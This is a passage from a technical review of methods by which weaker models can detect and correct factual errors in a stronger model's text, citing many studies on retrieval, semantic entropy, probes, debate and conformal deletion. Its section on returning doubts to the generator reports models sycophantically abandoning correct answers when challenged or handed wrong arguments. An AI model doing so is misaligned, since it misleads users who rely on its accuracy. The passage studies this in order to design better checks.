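FactCorrector keeps an edit only if its own assessment scores the new version higher, and the tests measure success with the same kind of assessment. This can produce an apparent gain even when the answers haven't improved. Suppose an edit makes no difference, and the assessment is equally likely to score any version two points too high or two points too low. In a quarter of cases, the original will score low and the edit high, so the system will keep the edit and record a gain of four points. In all other cases it will keep the original and record no gain. The average gain will be one point, the same as Granite's on the history answers.

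The history results suggest that the scores do vary like this, because precision with gpt-oss-120b fell from 69% to 67%. If the scores were consistent, a system that accepts only higher-scoring versions could not lower its average. However, another table in *FactCorrector* reports no change for the same test, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The advantage over RAC is also uncertain, since FactCorrector's gain in precision was significantly larger in only four of twelve comparisons.

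The study in which people checked thirty corrected answers at least partly avoids this problem. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones, so each answer gained about 1.5 true claims and lost about 1.2 on average. It preserved another 9.2% of the true claims only partially.

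With so few answers, both percentages could easily be off by ten points. The annotators also judged the corrections against the evidence the system had retrieved, so they might not have noticed if that evidence was wrong. But the result is a reason for caution about correcting a better generator. If 95% of the 6.7 claims in an average answer had been true, the system would, at the same rates, have fixed about 0.2 claims and lost about 1.8. Some of those losses would be deletions rather than new errors.

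### When a search finds nothing

A page about Teixeira might not mention his citizenship. This doesn't show that a claim about his citizenship is false, but a corrector may treat the omission as if it did.

In an example from Li and Flanigan, Llama 2 7B wrote a biography of the actress Sara Paxton, and GPT-3.5 corrected it from a retrieved page without labelling the claims first. The original gave Paxton an older brother called Sean. The corrected version made Paxton an only child who "does not have an older brother named Sean Paxton". It also included denials that Paxton had released a certain album or appeared in two productions, and a statement that Paxton's work for animal welfare was "not mentioned in the passage". Llama 2 had got much of the biography wrong, so some of these denials may well be right. With a more knowledgeable generator, most of them would probably be wrong.

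Suppose a generator with 95% precision makes 1,000 claims, and the retrieved pages don't mention 200 of them. If errors are as common among those 200 as elsewhere, 190 are true and 10 are false. A corrector that denies all 200 makes 190 true claims false and 10 false ones true, which lowers precision by 18 points, to 77%. One that deletes them all leaves precision unchanged but loses 190 true claims. RAC's policy of keeping them leaves the 10 errors in place but loses no true claims. Denying or deleting would do somewhat better if errors were more common among obscure claims, which pages are also less likely to cover. But even if half of the generator's 50 errors were in this group, 175 of the 200 claims would still be true.

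FactCorrector labels unverified claims separately and so avoids denying them, but it tries to delete them. Deletion may suit a generator that makes a lot up, but with a stronger generator it will mostly remove true claims that are hard to find evidence for.

### When pages are wrong or disagree

The choice of page matters more for some subjects than for others. In RAC's biography test, replacing the search results with pages known to be correct raised precision only from 88.2% to 88.4%, because the search had nearly always found the right page. One of the researchers also hand-checked 100 corrected GPT-4o answers to questions about common misconceptions and found errors in ten. In four, the errors came from bad search results, and in only one had the correction introduced a new error.

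On more varied claims, Santra and colleagues found larger differences. They scored edits by how closely the words kept, added and removed matched those in a reference correction. One older system, T5-Distant, scored 43.7 with evidence selected by people and 35.0 with evidence from a search. Another, ZeroFec-DA, fell only from 40.8 to 39.4, so switching to search evidence hurts some correctors much more than others. Santra and colleagues try to reduce the problem by correcting each claim several times, using pages from different search methods, and taking a majority vote, but this won't help if all the methods find copies of the same mistake.

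Old pages are a particular problem because they stay online after the facts change. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the record for most Album of the Year Grammys. A page from before February 2024 lists the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied on four wins, which was correct at the time. A newer page names Taylor Swift as the *artist* with the most wins, which is true but answers a narrower question. An unreliable site might republish the old figure under a 2026 date or invent a different winner. A corrector that always trusts the newest page would be wrong in several of these cases.

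Hu and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers change quickly. When the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed, they often had the right evidence but other pages misled them. Smaller models generally gained less from searching.

| Model | Right without search | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
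| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |

This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that small models read as well as large ones. In Li's trial reports, the small model answered one question from one relevant article, whereas on the web it has to decide what to search for and which pages to believe. Size explains only part of the difference, since Qwen3.8-27B gained slightly more than GPT-5.4. The search tools also differed between models. Checking an ordinary claim should be easier than this test, because some of the questions came from a set that experts had revised until leading models failed.

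Even careful researchers can't always keep their evidence up to date. Hu and colleagues examined apparent failures that were actually errors in the answer key, and found that 76% occurred because the true answer had changed since it was recorded. In another 10%, the page that once supported the answer no longer did.

### When the generator knows more than the page

Suppose a generator correctly writes that Teixeira won the UFC title in 2021, and the corrector finds a profile from earlier that year describing him as a contender who has never been champion. The profile comes from a respectable site and was accurate when published. A corrector that knows little about the sport has no reason to doubt it, and will replace the generator's correct claim with an outdated one. Even a recently trained corrector can therefore make outdated corrections when it relies on old documents.

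FactCorrector's calculation makes this more likely because every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, however accurate the generator is. Suppose that a search turns up a contradicting page for 80% of false claims and for 5% of true ones, because some pages are old, wrong or about someone else. If half of all claims are true, a claim that a page contradicts has a probability of being true of

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

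and correcting it makes sense. But if the generator is right 95% of the time, the probability is

0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 54%

The evidence is the same, but the claim is now slightly more likely to be true than false, so a corrector that sided with the page would be wrong more often than right. A second page that independently contradicted the claim would lower its probability of being true to about 7%. A corrector for a strong generator should therefore look for more than one contradicting source and check that they aren't all copied from the same original.

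## Using the stronger model's own uncertainty

A corrector with no knowledge of when Glover Teixeira became an American citizen can still check whether the generator was guessing the date. If it prompts the generator for the date ten times and gets ten different dates, the one in the original answer is probably wrong. The corrector only needs to be able to tell whether two dates match.

### Asking the same question again

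Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then write each one 20 more times with enough randomness for the versions to differ. ChatGPT compared every sentence of the original with every new version and judged whether the version supported it. A sentence was more suspect the fewer versions supported it. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 93% of the sentences this method flagged were false, compared with 73% for flagging at random. (GPT-3 made a lot of mistakes.)

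Two weaker models, an older version of GPT-3 and the open model LLaMA, failed at the comparison when prompted. But a small model trained to recognise contradictions did almost as well as ChatGPT, so a less knowledgeable corrector can make the comparison with the right training.

Counting matches is harder when the same answer comes in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version of their measure, p_c is the share of samples in group c, and

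semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here is what it gives for ten answers to the question about Teixeira's citizenship.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say November 2020 | 0 |
| Nine say November 2020, one says November 2019 | 0.33 |
| Four say 2020, three 2023, two 2019, one 2021 | 1.28 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| All say November 2023 | 0 |

The last row is a false answer that looks exactly as certain as the true one in the first row.

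Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of open models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, which Singh and colleagues also used for their detectors. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for having the model judge whether its own answer was true after seeing its other attempts. Dates caused some false alarms. In one example, the grouping step treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, although both were right.

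They also adapted the method to check finished text, as a corrector must. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

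Anyone who can send questions to the generator can check whether its answers agree, but this means paying for several more answers from the expensive model for every claim, which undercuts one of the main reasons for using a small corrector. Stopping as soon as the answers agree reduces the number of samples needed. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated this rule on hard science and maths questions and found that it needed about 20 samples on average instead of 50, without increasing errors.

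### Reading the generator's internal states

Someone who runs the generator on their own machines can instead use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity at each word and estimates whether the word belongs to a false claim. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers in which Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, had marked made-up names, dates and citations. They also tried adjusting the model slightly during training to make errors easier to detect. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, including the share of errors each method found when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details.

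| Method | AUROC, long answers | Errors found, long answers | AUROC, trivia | Errors found, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adjusted model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

If the rates for long answers held for a generator 95% of whose claims are true, the best probe would flag 36 of the 50 false claims in every 1,000 and 95 of the 950 true ones. About 27% of its flags would be right, compared with 5% for flagging at random. The flags would be useful for choosing which claims to look up, but a corrector that rewrote all the flagged claims from memory would introduce many errors. These figures are rough because Claude's marking was imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it missed about a fifth of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

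A corrector may not need access to the generator's internal states. Obeso and colleagues also had five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters read one another's answers, and a probe on the reader's internal states usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of a probe on the writer's. But larger readers did better, and every reader did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that small readers don't know enough to recognise some of the true claims that large models write. If so, a weak corrector using such a probe would wrongly doubt the same true claims it would doubt if it relied on its own memory.

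### Errors that the generator repeats

All of these methods work best when the generator is unsure of its answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025; a different Tan from the author of *FRED*) studies confident errors. It calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

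Uncertainty will probably reveal a smaller share of the errors as generators improve. Suppose a generator's error rate falls from 20% to 8%, and 5 percentage points of each rate come from errors it repeats every time. Resampling can't find those errors, and they grow from a quarter of the total to more than three-fifths.

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation. The drop in probe scores is more informative. They fell from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86, even when the probes were trained on questions of the same kind. This suggests that a model's internal states still contain some sign of a confident error, but a weaker one.

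Ding shows that on hard questions, a model's agreement with itself can be a poor sign that it is right. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. It was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so a checker could learn almost nothing from its agreement. In a much smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, but its agreement was a less reliable sign that the answer was right. These questions need reasoning as well as recall, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options.

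A second model can help with confident errors because it often makes different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same answer only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe on the generator with a probe on another model that read the same answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. So a model weaker than the generator helped, but less than half as much as a stronger one.

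Other evidence for checking answers with a second model comes mostly from models at least as good as the generator. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) detects confident errors by comparing answers from several models of similar size. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable a second model rates the words of the generator's answer. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. But the second model was the more accurate one in all four pairs the paper highlights, and on trivia without documents, the generator's own uncertainty was still the better guide in two of them. If the signal from a more accurate model can be less useful than the generator's own uncertainty, a corrector that knows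 less should probably check the generator's uncertainty first.

### Sending the doubt back

A corrector that suspects a claim is false could also let the generator decide what to do with it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to keep, retract or correct each claim that a probe flagged. The probe flagged 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

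The repair rate is therefore about 12% of all false claims, with another 20% withdrawn. For a generator with 95% precision, that repair rate allows a damage rate of only about 0.6%. Prasad and colleagues cut false claims by 58%, but 35 of those percentage points came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate. A corrector working on finished text would miss that part of the benefit.

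The generator may give up a true claim just because the corrector challenged it. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls changes from right to wrong regressive and changes from wrong to right progressive. When a corrector challenges a claim, a regressive change is damage and a progressive change is repair. However, the paper's tests of progressive changes include the right answer in the challenge, which a corrector that lacks the fact can't do.

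How often a model gives up its answer depends on how it is challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user instead asserted something false, models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested gave up its answer more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer.

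Wrong suggestions may do the most harm when they come with an argument written by another model. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved probability exercises after seeing a wrong suggestion. Performance fell by 34% on average when the suggestion included a mistaken solution written by another model, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of suggestion. A weak corrector explaining why it thinks a true date is wrong would produce much the same kind of text.

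Out of 1,000 claims, the best probe flagged 36 false ones and 95 true ones. Suppose a corrector sends all of these back to the generator. If the generator changes true claims as often as models changed their answers after "Are you sure?", it will lose 4 to 10 of them. If the corrector proposes a wrong alternative each time, it will lose 12 to 26. At the correction rate that Prasad and colleagues found, the generator would fix about 8 of the false claims. So expressing doubt alone might fix roughly as many claims as it loses, while proposing alternatives would do net harm unless enough of them were right. These rates come from different models and tasks, and Gemma had special training, so this is only an illustration. Either approach would lose far fewer true claims than having the corrector rewrite all 95 itself.

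Even that repair rate may be too much to expect for plain facts. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on factual questions, empty challenges made right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. Asking the question again didn't correct them either. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that an empty challenge can be useful feedback if the model has room to reason before it replies. The benefit depends on how well the model can tell when it is wrong. The two results may be compatible if reasoning helps mostly with answers that contain some working to check.

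Current models are better at resisting wrong challenges, at least when they can check the work. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct solution 96.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 92.5% of the time. But on problems they had already solved themselves, the commercial models rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions overall, with rates ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

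A corrector can avoid most of this pressure by not telling the generator about its doubt. It can start a new conversation, ask when Teixeira became a citizen, and object only if the answers differ.

### When the generator can check the objection

A model can judge an objection properly only if it has something to check it against. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this by leading models into an error and then trying to correct them. In one problem, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon told the model that the pens came to $27, so it answered $55. Kwon then reduced the conversation to a short note and gave the model a correction that pointed to the mistake without supplying the right total.

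The model could redo the sum if the note kept the prices and quantities, but neither a small model nor a leading one could recover the right answer from the $55 alone. Four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total. The other four declined to answer, but they usually gave the wrong total too when they had to fill in a form that left no way to decline. In a test with AI agents, models recovered the right action at most 14% of the time without the source information and 60% to 100% with it.

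Keeping the source prices and quantities in the note also protected models from false corrections. They still reached the right total when the correction was vague, pointed to the wrong step or confidently gave a wrong figure. Only the more capable models resisted repeated pressure or made-up prices.

The generator relies on memory for the month Teixeira became a citizen and can't recalculate it when the corrector objects, just as it can't recalculate the $55 without the prices. If the corrector attaches a page that states the date, the generator can compare that date with the one it remembers. But a wrong page could mislead it, much as the made-up prices misled Kwon's weaker models.

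### Letting a weaker model judge a debate

The roles can also be reversed, so that the stronger model raises the objections and the weaker one decides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model read both and, unlike in the group debates described earlier, decided alone whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with a version in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

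The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, out of 100.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
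| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic helped three of the five judges a lot but didn't help the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

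Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the split. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the successful pairs, the judges did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed after full debates. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% without a critic but only 31% with one, because it began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs and the weakest judge was among the failures.

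This method suits code and logic because the critic can point to something the judge can test, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. But if a critic says that Teixeira became a citizen in 2020, not 2023, a judge that doesn't know the date can only decide which model to believe. It is then in the same position as the judges that gained nothing because they treated the critic's words as testimony. A critic that is a copy of the generator will also tend to endorse errors the generator repeats confidently.

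Elasky and colleagues say their results don't show whether debate helps when a program can't verify the answer, but they cite earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. The debaters could present evidence from the passage. So when a weak judge has to check a bare fact, a critic that quotes a document is probably more useful than one that argues from memory.

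## Choosing whether to leave, flag, return or rewrite a claim

Suppose a generator writes that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023. A corrector answers the same question without seeing the text and gives November 2020. The corrector should rewrite a disputed claim like this only if the replacement is more likely to be true than the original. The net-change formula can't be used to decide this, because it measures whether a corrector helps over thousands of claims.

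### When two models disagree

Suppose the generator is right on 90% of claims of this kind and the corrector on 70%, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. Out of 100 claims, the models would agree on the 63 that both get right and disagree on the other 37. Only the generator would be right on 27 of those (0.9 × 0.3), only the corrector on 7 (0.1 × 0.7), and neither on 3 (0.1 × 0.3). The generator would be right in 73% of disagreements and the corrector in 19%, so if the corrector rewrote every claim it disagreed with, about four in five rewrites would be wrong.

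A good source can make the corrector more likely than the generator to be right when they disagree. If the corrector has read a page that makes it 97% likely to be right on the claim, it will be right in 76% of disagreements. This is well below 97% because the generator is usually right, so its different answer is evidence against the page.

Let p be the generator's chance of being right, q the corrector's, and r the chance that both are right. The chance that only the corrector is right is q − r, and the chance that only the generator is right is p − r. The difference is q − p, whatever r is. So when the two models disagree, the one that was more likely to be right beforehand is still more likely to be right, however much their errors overlap. But p and q have to be the chances for this kind of claim, since a model that is worse overall may be better on one subject.

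Overlapping errors and misplaced confidence do change how much a builder can gain from a disagreement. The table varies the example.

| Situation | Claims in dispute | Generator right | Corrector right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 90%, corrector 70% | 37% | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| A source lifts the corrector to 97% | 13% | 21% | 76% | 2% |
| The corrector is 97% sure but right only 85% of the time | 24% | 57% | 36% | 6% |
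| Corrector 70% overall, but 30% on the generator's errors | 33% | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| The same, and 60% of shared errors are identical | 29% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Generator 98%, corrector 97% with a source | 5% | 60% | 39% | 1% |

When both models find the same claims hard, the corrector is right in only about one in ten disagreements. If they also give the same wrong answers, the corrector will agree with some of the generator's errors. In the table's example, it agrees with 42% of them.

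The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions, and matching errors are probably much rarer for open questions about obscure facts.

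Poor calibration does more damage because it can reverse the decision. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 97% probability are right 97% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time, the corrector will rewrite a claim it should have left alone. A model's probabilities may be easier to calibrate when it reads from a document than when it answers from memory. Li trained a small trial-reading model, and the answers it gave a probability above 93% had an average probability of 98.4% and were right 97.4% of the time. But Li had adjusted the probabilities on other examples of the same task and didn't test them on different kinds of document.

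A builder also needs an unbiased estimate of the generator's accuracy, which the corrector can't supply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever the judge would have answered incorrectly. A weak corrector's estimate of the generator's accuracy will therefore be too low, making rewriting look better than it is.

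### Chow's rule and the middle options

A corrector doesn't have to choose between two doubtful dates. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Count a right answer as costing nothing, a wrong answer as costing 1 and a refusal as costing c. The system should answer only if

probability of the best answer > 1 − c

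and refuse otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for a yes-or-no question. With c = 0.2, the system should accept a claim above 80%, reject it below 20% and decline to judge in between.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost c to differ from case to case. Suppose a wrong birthplace is three times as bad as passing a claim to a person. Then c is a third, and a claim that is 73% likely to be true can stay. If a wrong drug dose is a hundred times as bad, c is 0.01, and a claim needs to be more than 99% likely to be true to stay without a check. A rewrite needs to meet the same standard, so even the source-backed rewrite, at 76%, would fall far short for the dose.

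Li's trial reader shows what refusing can achieve when the probabilities are good. Its 975 most confident answers, 80% of the total, contained 25 errors, while the other 243 contained 64. A person who checked only those 243 would find nearly three-quarters of the errors, and about one in every four answers checked would be wrong.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows, however, that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a corrector, that could mean separate thresholds for dates, names and doses, each set from labelled examples.

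Confidence is also a poor guide to cases unlike any in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a model declines because it can't separate the possible answers, from novelty rejection, where the case is too different from its training data. A claim about an event after the corrector's cutoff calls for novelty rejection. The corrector may be confident about who is president of Venezuela, so it needs a separate rule against correcting claims about recent events from memory.

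"Refuse" covers several actions, and they cost different amounts.

| Action | If the original is true | If the original is false | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Nothing lost | The error stays | None |
| Flag | The reader doubts a true claim | The reader has a warning | Too many flags and readers ignore them |
| Hedge | The claim loses force or detail | The error does less harm | Factual precision may rise for no good reason |
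| Delete | The reader loses the claim | The error goes | Nearby sentences may stop making sense |
| Look up | Usually confirmed | Often corrected | Searching, and wrong or outdated pages |
| Return to the generator | It may give up the claim | It may correct itself | More calls to the expensive model |
| Pass to a person | Usually confirmed | Usually corrected | Time and money |
| Rewrite from memory | It becomes false | It may become true, or false in a new way | Readers trust text that looks checked |

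In the first example, leaving a disputed claim gives a 27% chance of an error, and rewriting it from memory gives an 81% chance. Deleting the claim avoids the error but has a 73% chance of removing something true. Deletion is better than leaving the claim only if losing a true claim does less than about 37% as much harm as keeping a false one (0.27 ÷ 0.73). That may well be the case for an incidental detail in a medical leaflet, but probably isn't for a biography.

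Flagging every disagreement between the two models would mark 370 of every 1,000 claims, and 270 of those are true as the generator wrote them. Few readers would keep paying attention to the flags. A flag is more useful after a search has failed to settle whether the claim is true, and it should name the doubtful detail so that the reader knows what to check.

If 5% of disputed claims would still be wrong after a search, searching lowers the chance of an error from 27% to 5%, so it is worth doing unless the effort outweighs 22% of the harm from a false claim. Searches take so little effort that this will nearly always be true for claims that matter. The value of returning the claim to the generator is harder to estimate because, as earlier experiments showed, the generator may change a correct claim in response to a wrong objection.

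### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Deleting claims can come with a statistical guarantee. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score each for confidence, remove those below a cut-off and merge the rest into a new answer. They choose the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to control how often a system is wrong.

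People first label the claims in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which every surviving claim is true. With 50 answers and a target of 80%, it sorts the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 41st. A new answer would need some cut-off of its own, which is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the enlarged list. It therefore has 41 chances in 51, just over 80%, of being no higher than the one chosen. In general, for n answers and an accepted failure rate α, the method takes the cut-off in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

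probability that every remaining claim is true ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random scores. A weak model could therefore do the scoring, but it would have to delete more true claims to meet the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best practical results by having GPT-4 write five more answers and counting how often each claim recurred, which is one of the uncertainty signals described earlier.

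Removing roughly half of the claims in GPT-4 biographies raised the share with no false claim from under a third to about 80%. On questions from Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim by about 15 points. So many claims have to be removed because the guarantee covers whole answers. If 95% of claims are true and errors are independent, an answer with twenty claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely true.

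The guarantee has several conditions:

- The calibration questions and answers must be exchangeable with the new ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of topics and the same generator.
- The labels must be right. If annotators accept a falsehood because it is in Wikipedia, the guarantee covers agreement with Wikipedia.
- Merging the surviving claims must not add, lose or alter any of them.
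- The promise is an average over answers. A target of 80% could hide 95% on famous people and 50% on obscure ones.

An empty answer also counts as error-free. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets produced many empty or nearly empty answers. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and tested on answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in maths. Some scoring methods still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they behaved differently with other generators.

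In the same study, when the scorer had a reference text, a model with 184 million parameters, trained to judge whether one text supports another, matched or beat much larger language models while using less than a hundredth of the computing. This agrees with the earlier evidence on small models that read evidence. Removing claims may be the easiest job to give a small model, provided that readers can accept shorter answers and someone recalibrates the cut-off for every new generator.

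### Handing a few claims to a weaker model

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, no matter who handles the case next. Learning to defer takes into account how good that next decision-maker is. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel found that a model trained this way adapted to the other decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses and was more accurate than one that only learned to reject. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train a classifier and a rejector together from samples of the expert's decisions.

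Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two models when consulting the second has a cost c. Hand over a case only if

chance that the second model is right − chance that the first is right > c

This rule adds a penalty, c, to the rule for a disputed claim. For a corrector, c could include the extra harm of an error in text that readers believe has been checked.

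Many systems use only the first model's confidence to decide what to hand to a second model, passing on whatever the first is least sure of. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works if ranking cases by the first model's doubt gives the same order as ranking them by the expected gain from handing them over. The two orders match if the second model is equally reliable on everything, but they can differ if it is a specialist. Suppose a corrector knows football well and medicine badly, and the generator is least sure of its medical claims. Handing over the doubtful claims would send the corrector the medical ones, which it is worst at, instead of the football ones, where it could help.

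An experiment on medical case reports shows that a model with lower overall accuracy can still help a better one. In *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026), BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, decided whether sentences from the reports described a harmful drug reaction. It could hand sentences to GPT-5-nano, which was worse at the task. The table gives results on 500 sentences. F1 combines the share of reactions found with the share of positive answers that were correct.

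| Method | Handed to GPT-5-nano | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT alone | 0% | 0.911 | 94.8% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 0.765 | 83.4% |
| Random handover | 7% | 0.903 | 93.8% |
| Learned handover | 7% | 0.928 | 95.8% |
| Perfect choice of model | 2% | 0.945 | 96.8% |

BioBERT recognised explicit wording such as "caused by" but missed hedged reports, such as stomach discomfort that might be related to a medicine. GPT-5-nano found more of these but raised more false alarms. A simple statistical model learned to predict BioBERT's errors from 18 features, including BioBERT's uncertainty and the wording of the sentence, and sent GPT-5-nano the sentences where an error seemed likely. Sending the same number of randomly chosen sentences made the results worse.

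The gain is only five sentences in 500, which could easily be luck, and some handovers replaced a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-5-nano was weaker only at this task; it probably knows far more about the world than BioBERT does. Everything it needed was also in the sentence. The experiment supports using a less accurate model whose errors differ, but it provides little evidence about a less knowledgeable one that corrects dates from memory.

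Li's trial reader gave a similar but less encouraging result. Of the 1,218 questions, the second model, Gemma 4 31B, correctly answered 37 that the trained reader got wrong, but missed 100 that the reader got right. When the reader handed over the 10% of questions it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.4%, or eight more right answers. At 20% it fell to 91.7%, and at 50% to 87.7%. Li didn't claim an improvement even at 10%, and with another version of the reader the same step lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

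Li also tried handing over the questions on which Gemma was most confident. Accuracy stayed at about 92.7% with 10% of questions handed over and 92.6% with half. Gemma was probably most confident on questions that both models could answer, so its confidence did little to identify the reader's mistakes. Letting a corrector overrule the generator whenever the corrector is highly confident may also fail to improve accuracy, or may reduce it if the corrector is badly calibrated.

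### Using disagreement without knowing the truth

Learning when to hand over usually requires labelled examples. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, do without them by treating the stronger model's answers as a stand-in for the truth. In their setting, a weak model answers first and a program decides whether to call a stronger one. The aim is to make the call when the strong model is likelier to be right, which isn't the same as making it whenever the weak model is likely to be wrong, since some questions defeat both. Their score is

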